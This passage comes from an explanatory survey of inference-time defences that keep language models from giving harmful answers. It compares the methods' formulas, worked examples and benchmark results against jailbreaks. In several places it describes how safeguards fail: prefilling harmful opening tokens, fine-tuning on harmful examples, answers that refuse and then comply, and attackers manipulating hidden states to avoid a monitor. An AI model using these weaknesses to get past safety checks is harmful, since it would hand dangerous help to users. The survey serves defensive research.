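The same formula shows why the strength of the subtraction, α, matters. On most tokens of a harmless answer, the two prompts should give nearly the same probabilities. With α = 0.5, each probability is then replaced by its square root, which flattens the distribution but preserves the ranking. With α = 1, every token gets the same score of 1, so nonsense becomes as likely as the right word. Proxy tuning doesn't have this problem, because the large model's own probabilities remain when the other two cancel out.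 Zhong and colleagues observed that performance fell when α was too large, for example 1.1.

ROSE added little to models that already had extensive training on human preferences. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of safety and responsibility, accuracy rose by 3.68 percentage points for Alpaca, which had only instruction tuning, by 0.64 for InternLM-chat and by 0.06 for Qwen-chat. Qwen-chat started at 89.19%, so it had less room to improve. Safety training may also limit the gains, because a model that resists the reverse prompt produces little harmful behaviour for ROSE to subtract. Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE helps most when the reverse prompt makes the model behave much worse. When a jailbreak prompt preceded each request, however, ChatGPT judged that ROSE improved the answers of two safety-tuned models, one of them Llama 2 Chat.

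The reverse prompt accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhong and colleagues instead subtracted the scores of the model with no system prompt, Alpaca's accuracy on CValues still rose from 68.80% to 71.42%, compared with 72.49% for the full method. Subtracting these scores strengthens whatever the normal safety prompt adds. However, this version lowered accuracy on another test, SafetyBench.

SafeInfer combines a change to the model's internal activations with a subtraction. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, first show the model examples of unsafe questions with safe answers and average the activations these produce in selected parts of the network. They add the resulting vector, multiplied by a constant, to the model's activations while it answers. Call the probabilities after this change *p′*. A second model, deliberately fine-tuned on harmful answers, supplies the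 probabilities *h*. The decoding step then computes

score = *p′* − λ*C*, where *C* is the larger of *p′* and *h* for each token, rescaled to sum to one.

For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, *p′* might be 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "I", while *h* is 0.95 and 0.05. The larger values are 0.95 and 0.40, which become 0.70 and 0.30 when rescaled to sum to 1. With λ = 0.5, subtracting half of each from *p′* gives scores of 0.248 for "Sure" and 0.252 for "I", so "I" now ranks slightly higher. Tokens that the harmful model makes more likely lose the largest share of their probability, while the rest shrink in proportion to their own probability and keep their order.

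On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Banerjee and colleagues report an attack success rate of 49.1% for undefended Llama 2 Chat, 23.6% with the added vector alone, 5.5% with the subtraction alone and 3.6% with both. SafeDecoding reached 6.4% in the same test. The subtraction evidently accounts for most of the reduction. But the undefended rate is surprisingly high, since Xu and colleagues measured 2% for the same model on the same requests. They used a system prompt that stresses safety, and a different prompt or judge could explain the gap. The improvement may be much smaller if the model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, because the defence then has few successful attacks left to prevent.

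The four methods differ mainly in the source of their safety signal:

| Method | How it scores a token | Safety signal | Tokens affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDecoding | *p* + α(*p′* − *p*) | Copy of the model fine-tuned on refusals | First two |
| Proxy tuning | *s*(large) + *s*(small, tuned) − *s*(small, untuned) | Effect of tuning on a small model | All |
| ROSE | *s*(normal) − α × *s*(reverse) | The model's response to a harmful system prompt | All |
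| SafeInfer | *p′* − λ*C* | Safe examples and a model fine-tuned on harmful answers | All |

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared AlignBeam with proxy tuning and a form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts one set of scores from another. AlignBeam, which mixes in an anchor model's probabilities at the start of an answer, did better on five of six sets of harmful requests. The researchers developed AlignBeam themselves, and their comparison used only one main model.

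### Why the opening tokens can be enough

SafeDecoding can stop after two tokens because safety training itself often acts mainly on the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. They fed both kinds of model the same harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests and measured how far the next-token probabilities diverged at each position. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it with much the same probabilities as the base model.

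Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 80% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 90%. The probability of the whole answer falls from 72% to 0.09%, and the model looks safe. But if something else supplies the first token, the model still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

Qi and colleagues showed that the opening of an answer can make the rest safer or more harmful. They made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a fixed phrase. The share of harmful answers from Llama 2 fell from 68.6% to 14.4% with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with the longer phrase. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and base models learn this pattern in pretraining. Conversely, Llama 2 Chat produced harmful answers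 to 42.1% of requests when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied forty.

They suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In training based on human preferences, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful beginning, so the training rarely penalises it for what would come next.

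The same weakness affects fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six weight updates. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was lower, at 23.4% for dialogue summaries and 3.3% for school mathematics. A training rule that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values limited these two rates to 3.2% and 2.0%. An anchor model left out of the fine-tuning could, in principle, protect the same tokens at decoding time.

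Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the refusal came after a harmful beginning of up to 100 tokens. When attacks started the answer with forty harmful tokens, this training cut their success rate from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged method suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on models from 2023, so its gains may not carry over to models whose safety training reaches this far into the answer.

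### Answers that refuse and then comply

A method that controls only the opening of a response cannot guarantee that the rest is safe. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 responses under SafeDecoding, about 12%, first rejected the harmful request and then agreed to it. Qi and colleagues found the same problem in base models, where about one answer in seven was harmful even when it began with "I apologize".

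SafeDecoding's attack success rates mostly miss such answers. Xu and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", whatever came after it. They also had GPT-4 rate each response for harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). For Guanaco, another chat model, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's attack success rate from 100% to 2%, but the average harm score was 2.54. If every response with a refusal phrase had been harmless, the average could not have exceeded 1.08, even if the other 2% had all scored 5. Many of the apparent refusals must therefore have contained something harmful. On Vicuna, the average for the same attack was 1.08, so the low attack success rate there seems accurate.

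The obvious remedy is to steer more tokens. Chawla and colleagues found that mixing over three tokens gave most of the benefit on one model. But when they mixed over 6 tokens on a mathematics model, it refused and then complied anyway, which stopped when they extended the mixing to 20 tokens.

Steering every token can ruin the answer. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied contrastive decoding to every token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, subtracting the scores of an uncensored version of the model with an unsafe system prompt. Raising α from 0 to 1 reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality of responses that had needed no intervention, as rated by another language model, fell from 64.5 to almost zero. We would expect this loss of quality from the formula for ROSE at α = 1, where the subtraction removes everything the two sets of scores have in common.

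Hu and colleagues got a better result by subtracting only when a separate safety classifier flagged the text so far. At the same strength, the harmful share fell to 4.57% and the quality score was 49.63. Selective steering needs a signal that detects harm partway through an answer, and the model itself may be able to supply one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's internal activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than activations at the answer's own tokens, and the separation improved as the answer grew.

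## How do methods that score, search or go back work?

A method that can recognise harm in a half-written answer can choose between several continuations, delete recent text and try again, or end the answer, without adjusting probabilities. Safe beam search only chooses between continuations, one token at a time.

### Searching within a safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduced InferenceGuard, a search that gives every answer a fixed allowance of harm. Two outside models supply the scores. A cost model rates the harm that each new token adds, and a reward model rates how helpful the answer is. The allowance was 10 in the experiments, and every token's cost reduces it:

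budget left = previous budget − safety cost of the new token

The full formula also divides by 0.999 at each step, which gives later costs slightly less weight. The search then works as follows:

1. Sample *N* continuations of 32 tokens each from the main model.
2. Subtract each continuation's safety cost from its budget.
3. Give a large penalty to any continuation that has used up its budget, and score the others by helpfulness.
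4. If every continuation has used up its budget, sample a second round, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.
5. Keep the best quarter and repeat, up to 128 tokens.

Suppose an answer has 3 units of its budget left and the search has four continuations to choose from. The numbers are invented.

| Continuation | Safety cost | Budget left | Helpfulness | Result |
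| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | −2.0 | 9 | penalised |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 | kept |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | dropped |
| D | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4 | dropped |

Safe beam search would discard A and B as the riskier half. InferenceGuard keeps B, because cost doesn't affect the score as long as some budget remains. The search therefore tends to use up its budget, and Ji and colleagues observed that the highest total costs ended up just under it. On a harmless request, no continuation comes near the budget, so InferenceGuard avoids the needless cuts that safe beam search makes.

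An optional critic, a network of about 0.7 billion weights, uses the main model's internal state to predict whether the budget will last to the end of the answer and how helpful the finished answer will be.

### What the guarantee covers

Ji and colleagues prove that a search of this kind can be safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. They treat generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the text so far, each action is a token, and a policy assigns probabilities to the next token. They add the remaining budget to the state and make the task cost (the negative of helpfulness) infinite once the budget runs out, which makes the limit part of the score.

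Under the theorem, an optimal policy for this new problem keeps the total safety cost within the budget with probability one, provided that such a policy exists and its expected cost is finite. The proof is that if answers that exceed the budget had any positive probability, say 0.001, the expected cost would include 0.001 times infinity and could not be finite.

This is stronger than a limit on the average cost. A limit of 10 on the average would allow half of the answers to have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 20.

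The result rests on several assumptions:

- Some policy must be able to keep every answer within the budget. A policy that always refuses would normally do.
- The cost model must be able to score unfinished answers.
- Safety costs must never be negative, so that the total cannot fall.
- The task cost and the transitions between states must meet technical conditions of boundedness and continuity.

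The cost model's scores don't always meet the requirement that costs are never negative, since Ji and colleagues report average costs as low as −4.21. Unless the search treats negative scores as zero, a harmless opening could offset the cost of a harmful passage later.

The theorem also describes the optimal policy, which the search only approximates. The search samples a limited number of continuations, uses a finite penalty and keeps the last round's continuations even if they all exceed the budget. If each continuation had a 1% chance of staying within the budget, 128 independent samples would all exceed it 28% of the time.

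The theorem guarantees safety only as measured by the cost model. If that model gives a harmful passage a cost of zero, the passage uses none of the budget and the theorem still holds. A larger search finds more safe answers, but it can also make such errors more common in the output. If the cost model wrongly passes 1% of harmful continuations and its errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 128 harmful continuations passes, and the search would then select a continuation that passed.

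### What InferenceGuard achieved

Ji and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test prompts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. The table gives the share of answers that stayed within the budget.

| Decoding | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Beam search with the budget | 58.9% | 97.4% |
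| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 100% |

The experiment covers all four arms, and the search helped both models, but the same cost model guided the search and scored the results. Beaver's 100% means that all its answers were within budget according to the cost model that had helped select them, and an independent judge might disagree. Even by this favourable measure, 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget, so the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to the practical search. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

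Judging blocks of 32 tokens seems to preserve text quality. ARGS, an earlier method that scores every candidate token separately, kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the budget when guided by the cost model. But ARGS's average reward was 0.01, compared with 10.27 for InferenceGuard. Most of its answers were very short, and the published examples break off or make little sense.

On Alpaca, InferenceGuard without the critic did about 29 percentage points better than beam search with the budget. Both used 128 samples per round and blocks of the same length, and the main difference is that InferenceGuard samples a second round after a failure. The second round apparently helped about as much as the budgeted beam search itself, and far more than the critic, which added 3 points. On Beaver, where failures were rare, the second round added only 2 points.

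### Deleting text and trying again

InferenceGuard retries a block before adding it to the answer, while other methods go back over text already in the answer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes RAIN, a 2023 method, as combining self-evaluation with rewinding during generation. The model rates its own partial text, and a poor rating sends generation back to an earlier point. RAIN needs no outside judge, but a harmful passage does not trigger a rewind if the model fails to recognise it as harmful.

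CARE gives the job of detection to a separate guard model. Hu and colleagues developed it after finding that contrastive decoding on every token ruined the answers. It works as follows:

1. The system holds back the newest 40 tokens in a buffer, so the user sees the text with a delay.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
3. If the guard finds harm, the system deletes the buffer and restores the model's internal state from 40 tokens earlier.
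4. The system then shows the model the request and the rejected answer, and asks for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
5. The self-criticism fills the new buffer and becomes part of the answer. If the guard still finds harm, the system repeats the process, up to five times.

The self-criticism probably works for the same reason as the fixed refusal phrases that Qi and colleagues tried. But CARE places the apology in the middle of an answer, where ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to change course. A false alarm would interrupt a harmless answer with an apology that the user can see.

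The buffer also limits how far CARE can go back. If the guard detects the harm within 40 tokens of where it begins, the user sees none of it. But if a plan looks harmless until its last ingredient, the user has already seen the earlier steps.

Hu and colleagues tested three ways of rewriting the deleted text on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts from BeaverTails, a safety-testing dataset. Without a defence, 12.28% of the answers were harmful. Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the method's answer to its own.

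| Rewriting method after a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 |

Self-criticism and contrastive decoding were almost equally safe. Both use the guard and the rollback, which suggests that these provide much of the protection, while the rewriting method has more effect on quality.

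With self-criticism, CARE made users wait for 57.06 tokens on average. The initial buffer accounts for 40 of these, and each rewrite adds another 40, so CARE made about 0.43 rewrites per answer. Without a defence, only about one answer in eight was harmful, so either the guard must have stopped some answers that the final judge would have accepted, or some harmful answers must have needed several rewrites.

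### Asking the model for a warning

A separate guard may be unnecessary if the main model already represents the harm in what it writes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for that disclaimer before the answer is finished.

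At a random 20% of decoding steps, SafeProbing appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text and measures the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" as the next words. It averages −log *p* over the tokens of that phrase, so a lower value means a more probable warning. If the average falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability above about 13.5% per token, the system stops and returns a fixed refusal.

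One of the published examples is a jailbroken answer about identity theft:

| Point in the answer | Average −log *p* | Probability per token | Result of a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General introduction | 4.37 | 1.3% | continue |
| First practical instructions | 0.16 | 85% | stop |
| Closing remarks on prevention | 5.29 | 0.5% | continue |

Checking the introduction or the finished text would have missed the harm. For a school mathematics problem, the values stayed between 8.5 and 10.

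The method resembles reading the harmfulness tag, since both measure how well a warning would fit the text so far. However, SafeProbing doesn't need tagged pretraining data, because "illegal and unethical" already has a meaning in ordinary language. The added prefix may also make a fixed threshold more practical. A harmfulness tag becomes less probable as untagged text accumulates, whereas after "Note that this is", a comment has already begun and only its content is undecided. The values depend heavily on the exact wording. On harmful answers from one jailbreak, the average was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 2.28 for "against the law", which would often miss the threshold.

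Zhao and colleagues tested SafeProbing and SafeDecoding with 520 harmful requests and seven jailbreaks, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. SafeProbing cut the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 4.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 87.7% to 1.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has weaker safety training. SafeDecoding, which steers only the first two tokens, did little against these jailbreaks, leaving the rates at 67.3% and 80.7%.

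For three of the attacks, they also varied how often the check took place. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen.

| When SafeProbing checks | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 73.3% | 79.6% | 94.4% |
| Finished answer only | 71.2% | 66.9% | 38.5% |
| 5% of steps | 6.9% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% of steps | 4.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

For Qwen, the result depended on when the answer was checked, perhaps because its harmful answers often end reassuringly, as in the identity theft example. For Mistral, checking only the finished answer already reduced the three rates to between 9% and 24%.

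In these results, the original model writes the answer while a copy performs the checks, after being fine-tuned on about a thousand examples to react more strongly to harm. Without the fine-tuning, the average success rate of the same three attacks was 9.7% instead of 6.9% for Qwen, and 12.6% instead of 2.2% for Mistral. The original models therefore already had most of the signal needed to detect harm. Fine-tuning also reduced false alarms on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 23 to 18 for Qwen and from 17 to 11 for Mistral.

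### Tracking the model's internal state

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, read the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes for each token. They recorded these vectors for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions and described each group by its average position and its spread. While the model writes, TrajGuard compares each new vector with both groups:

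risk = distance from the harmless group − distance from the malicious group

The distances account for how widely each group spreads in each direction. To prevent a single odd word from causing an alarm, the method combines readings from eight layers of the network and smooths them over recent tokens. It raises an alarm only after three consecutive readings above a threshold.

An alarm pauses the answer while the main model judges whether the request and the partial answer are safe. If it answers "unsafe", generation ends, and if it answers "safe", the risk score resets and the answer continues. Without this check, the false positive rate on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the complete method.

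Liu and colleagues tested twelve jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives average attack success rates. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, checked only the prompts.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard on the prompt | TrajGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 75% | 9% | 10% |
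| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

The advantage over the prompt filter is small, and on Mistral the filter did slightly better. The count is also lenient, because an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the maximum harm score of 5. A harmful answer that scored 4 therefore counted as a successful defence.

TrajGuard did best relative to the filter when the prompt hid its purpose. For DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, 33% of attacks on Vicuna got past Qwen3Guard and 16% past TrajGuard. Liu and colleagues explain that a disguised prompt puts the model in an internal state much like the one a harmless prompt produces, but that this state moves towards the malicious group once the model writes out practical steps. TrajGuard interrupted most attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but DeepInception only after about 86. Without a buffer, the user would already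 have seen those tokens.

Some of the remaining failures came from the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks, DeepInception's success rate fell from 16% to 0% on Vicuna and from 19% to 6% on Mistral. Both tests used the same alarm, so in many of these cases the alarm had gone off and the main model had then approved its own harmful text. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could try to manipulate the hidden states to avoid triggering the alarm.

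### Adjusting the prompt's numbers

Test-Time Safety Alignment changes the model's input, as a system prompt does, rather than how the model chooses tokens. It therefore strictly falls outside the definition of a decoding-time method. A model first converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias adjust these vectors separately for each prompt until the answer becomes harmless.

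The safety signal is OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. The method generates an answer of 128 tokens and takes the highest score. If the score is 0.1 or more, the method tries small random changes to the embeddings, generates an answer for each, and estimates which direction lowers the score:

*g* = average of [(score after change *U* − original score) / μ] × *U*

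Here, μ sets the size of the changes. The embeddings then move slightly in the direction of −*g*. Suppose the original answer scores 0.60, one change lowers this to 0.50 and another raises it to 0.75. With μ = 0.1, the weights are −1.0 and +1.5, so the embeddings move towards the first change and, more strongly, away from the second. A limit on the angle between the old and new embeddings keeps the prompt close to its original meaning, and the process runs for at most ten rounds.

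Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models with 1 to 20 billion weights on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of prompts with flagged answers fell from 218 to zero, usually after a single adjustment. The number also fell to zero for three other models, but for Gemma 3 1B it fell only from 278 to 59. In every case, the tokens nearest to the adjusted embeddings were still those of the original prompt, so the wording had not changed.

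The zeros are less impressive because the moderation service supplied both the target and the final measurement, and the process continued until that service gave a low score or ten rounds had passed. A simple filter that replaced every flagged answer with a refusal would also have reached zero. The more interesting result is how often such small changes to the input produced a different answer. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the models generated text with very little randomness.

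The service also doesn't measure whether an answer complies with the harmful request. It can give a high score to a refusal that repeats the request, and could give a low score to harmful instructions that are calmly worded. Without a second judge, it is hard to tell how many of the new answers were safe.

Gemma's results may reflect its small embeddings or its weak safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that their method amplifies a model's existing safety training and cannot fully replace it.

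### How they differ from safe beam search

| Method | Who supplies the signal | Text it judges | What happens when every option is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe beam search | The model, through the harmfulness tag | Answer so far plus one token | Keeps the less risky half |
| InferenceGuard | Outside cost model, optional critic | Blocks of 32 tokens, with a forecast from the critic | Samples once more, then continues anyway |
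| RAIN | The model's rating of its own text | Partial answer | Rewinds |
| CARE | Outside guard model | Answer so far, every 20 tokens | Rewrites up to five times |
| SafeProbing | The model, through a warning phrase | Answer so far, at random steps | Returns a fixed refusal |
| TrajGuard | The model's hidden states and its own verdict | Answer so far, at every token | Ends the answer |
| Test-Time Safety Alignment | Outside moderation service | Complete answer of 128 tokens | Adjusts up to ten times |

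The source of the signal determines what a developer needs before using a method. Safe beam search requires tagged training data, while SafeProbing and TrajGuard work with existing models whose internals are accessible. An outside judge can detect harm that the main model misses, but it also makes errors of its own, and a search may find harmful outputs that the judge scores as safe.

Looking only one token ahead is a particular weakness against jailbreaks. In the identity theft example, the model's own signal did not mark the introduction as harmful, and TrajGuard usually needed 18 to 33 tokens to detect an attack. If the harmfulness tag behaves similarly, safe beam search has little information about harm when it chooses the opening. By the time the tag probabilities rise, all ten beams may share the same cooperative opening, and the search cannot go back. InferenceGuard partly avoids this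 by comparing longer blocks, and CARE partly avoids it by deleting text after the harm appears.

The methods also differ in whether they need the model to produce a good alternative. Safe beam search and InferenceGuard can only select from what the model generates, so they are weakest when a jailbreak has made every likely continuation harmful. SafeProbing and TrajGuard can stop without an alternative, but a false alarm then loses the whole answer. Safe beam search could use a similar stop, returning a refusal instead of continuing with the least bad beam if a warning phrase still seemed probable after every surviving beam.

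## How much did safe beam search add to safety pretraining?

Maini and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 600 billion tokens. They trained the standard version on raw web text. They trained the safety-pretrained version on filtered and rewritten web text, plus refusal dialogues and moral education texts. The third version combined safety pretraining with safe beam search. They measured attack success rates after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics.

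| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining and safe beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

These percentages come from the first version of the study, from April 2025. Maini and colleagues later published it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The base models took the text-continuation test, while the tuned models answered requests from the standard sets HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and TDC, so the first row is not directly comparable with the other two.

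### Splitting the headline result

The study's headline result is a fall from 38.8% to about 8% after benign fine-tuning. The data measures account for 15.8 points (38.8 to 23.0) and safe beam search for the other 14.7 (23.0 to 8.3). An operator who adopts the safety-pretrained model but keeps ordinary decoding should expect a rate near 23% on this test.

Maini and colleagues also write that the standard base model's 44% is four times the 11% of their safety-pretrained model, but the 11% includes the effect of safe beam search. Without the search, the safety-pretrained model's rate was 28.8%, about a third lower than the standard model's.

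The two contributions are almost equal in percentage points when the search is counted second, as it was here. The data measures removed 41% of the original successful requests, and the search then removed 64% of those that remained. If each removed the same proportion in the reverse order, the search would lower the rate from 38.8% to 14.0%, a drop of 24.8 points, and the data measures would lower it by only another 5.7. Nobody has tested whether the proportions would hold in that order.

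After instruction tuning, there is almost nothing left to improve. A rate of 0.7% is seven harmful answers per 1,000 requests, and judge errors could account for that many, so this row is weak evidence for or against a benefit from the search. The tuned models already refuse plain harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure what the search would add against requests that get past those refusals.

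Benign fine-tuning on school mathematics raised attack success rates. Maini and colleagues write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled and that their own models became only marginally less safe, but their figure shows much larger changes. The standard model's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of 24, and the safety-pretrained model's from 0.7% to 23.0%. Even with safe beam search, the rate rose from zero to 8.3%. Safety pretraining reduced the damage, but the model still answered almost a quarter of harmful requests, so it was hardly robust to fine-tuning.

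The search still worked after the mathematics training, which probably made the tag less likely everywhere but didn't necessarily change how the candidates rank. The search also needs some of the model's candidates to be safe. The fall to 8.3% suggests that fine-tuning made refusals less probable but still left some among the candidates.

### What changed along with the decoding

The 14.7 points probably measure more than the decoding method. The safety-pretrained model scored 23.0% without the search, the same as a model that Maini and colleagues trained with all the data measures except tags. If it is the same model, then moving to the last column of the table changed several things at once:

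- Pretraining now included harmful text with tags in it.
- A tenth of the completions from one safety dataset in the instruction tuning also had tags.
- Beam search replaced ordinary decoding.
- At each step, the search discarded the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.

Only the last change is specific to safe beam search. The effect of safe beam search could be smaller than 14.7 points if the tags made the model safer by themselves, or larger if the extra harmful text made it less safe. Beam search could also help without any safety signal. For example, a model that would open with a refusal 70% of the time under random sampling would still comply fairly often, while beam search would tend to choose the refusal. Maini and colleagues did not report results for ordinary beam search on the tagged model, which would have isolated the effect of the safety signal.

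The study also measured over-refusal for the standard and safety-pretrained models but not for the model with safe beam search, so it did not check whether the model stayed equally helpful once safe beam search was added.

### Which data measures helped?

Maini and colleagues added the measures in safety pretraining one at a time and tested each model after benign fine-tuning to find out which ones mattered.

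| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% | – |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education texts | 23.0% | −2.1 |

The last rate is uncertain because the study's text gives 20.0% and its figure gives 23.0%. 23.0% is more likely, since the comparison of the three versions also shows it. If 20.0% were right, the data measures would account for 18.8 points of the headline fall and the move to safe beam search for 11.7.

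Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. In the table, its gain is the smallest of the three additions, and would be even if the final rate were 20.0%. But moral education was added last, when the other measures had already prevented many of the harmful answers, so the table doesn't establish which measure would prevent the most by itself.

The data measures didn't noticeably weaken the models' general abilities. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with the full set of measures, though accuracy on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The published results have no entry for a tagged model.

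Surprisingly, filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues also found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary decoding. But they compared these models with models that had the other measures, not with models trained on raw text, so their result is stronger evidence that those measures help than that filtering does harm.

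Filtering may also fail because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented medical world called MedSafetyWorld. The training texts state what drugs do, for example that drug B leads to heart failure, which is a useful warning. The reverse statement, which names a drug that causes heart failure, counts as harmful because it tells a poisoner what to use.

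They trained small, 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of these texts, then trained the models to refuse harmful questions. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker supplies the start of the answer, and after benign fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attacker starts the answer | After benign fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
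| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |

Even with the harmful statements removed, the models could still infer them from the warnings. Removing the warnings too prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.46% to 53.89%. Such inference explains why filtering can fail to make a model safer, but not why filtering led to a higher attack success rate than training on raw text in the experiment by Maini and colleagues.

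Rewriting did worse than filtering in the MedSafetyWorld study but much better than filtering in the web-text study. It may work less well in MedSafetyWorld's invented world because the model still learns the dangerous link from a template that names the drug and calls the outcome dangerous. Rewritten web pages don't have to contain anything so directly usable. I'd give more weight to the web-text study because it used larger models and real text, although neither study settles the question.

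### When should the measures start?

Sam and colleagues varied when the safety measures entered pretraining. Their models also had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens. Each run began with safe text only, and the measures started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Stage | Top-k sampling | Safe beam search |
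| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 0% or 20% | 0% |

Safe beam search worked best with the earliest start at every stage, except against GCG's optimised attack strings, where a start at 20% or 60% worked better. Top-k sampling mostly did better when the model had first trained on some safe text. An earlier version of the study concluded more simply that introducing the measures earlier consistently makes base models safer, even though the 20% and 60% starts already gave better results under top-k sampling.

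A later start also means less safety data. The model that started at 0% had the measures for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for the 20% start and 240 billion for the 60% start. For safe beam search, the advantage of starting early could therefore come from training on more tags rather than training on them sooner. The amount of safety data can't explain the top-k results in the same way, because the models with less of it often did better.

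Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from training on general safe text before the measures begin. Another possibility is that tagging has a drawback under ordinary decoding. Tagged passages are still harmful text, and a model trains on them from the beginning if the measures start at 0% of pretraining. Safe beam search can use the tags to avoid what the model learned from those passages, but top-k sampling ignores the tags.

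These differences may also be partly due to chance. Sam and colleagues averaged the top-k results over five samples, which accounts for randomness in decoding but not for variation between pretraining runs. Each run took 32 H100 processors six to seven days, so repeating them all several times would be expensive.

### Do tags help under ordinary decoding?

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with and without tags, which could in principle separate the effect of the tags from that of the search. However, they compared the two sets using linear classifiers, or probes, which did best on models that had tags from the start. Without tags, starting early helped only slightly.

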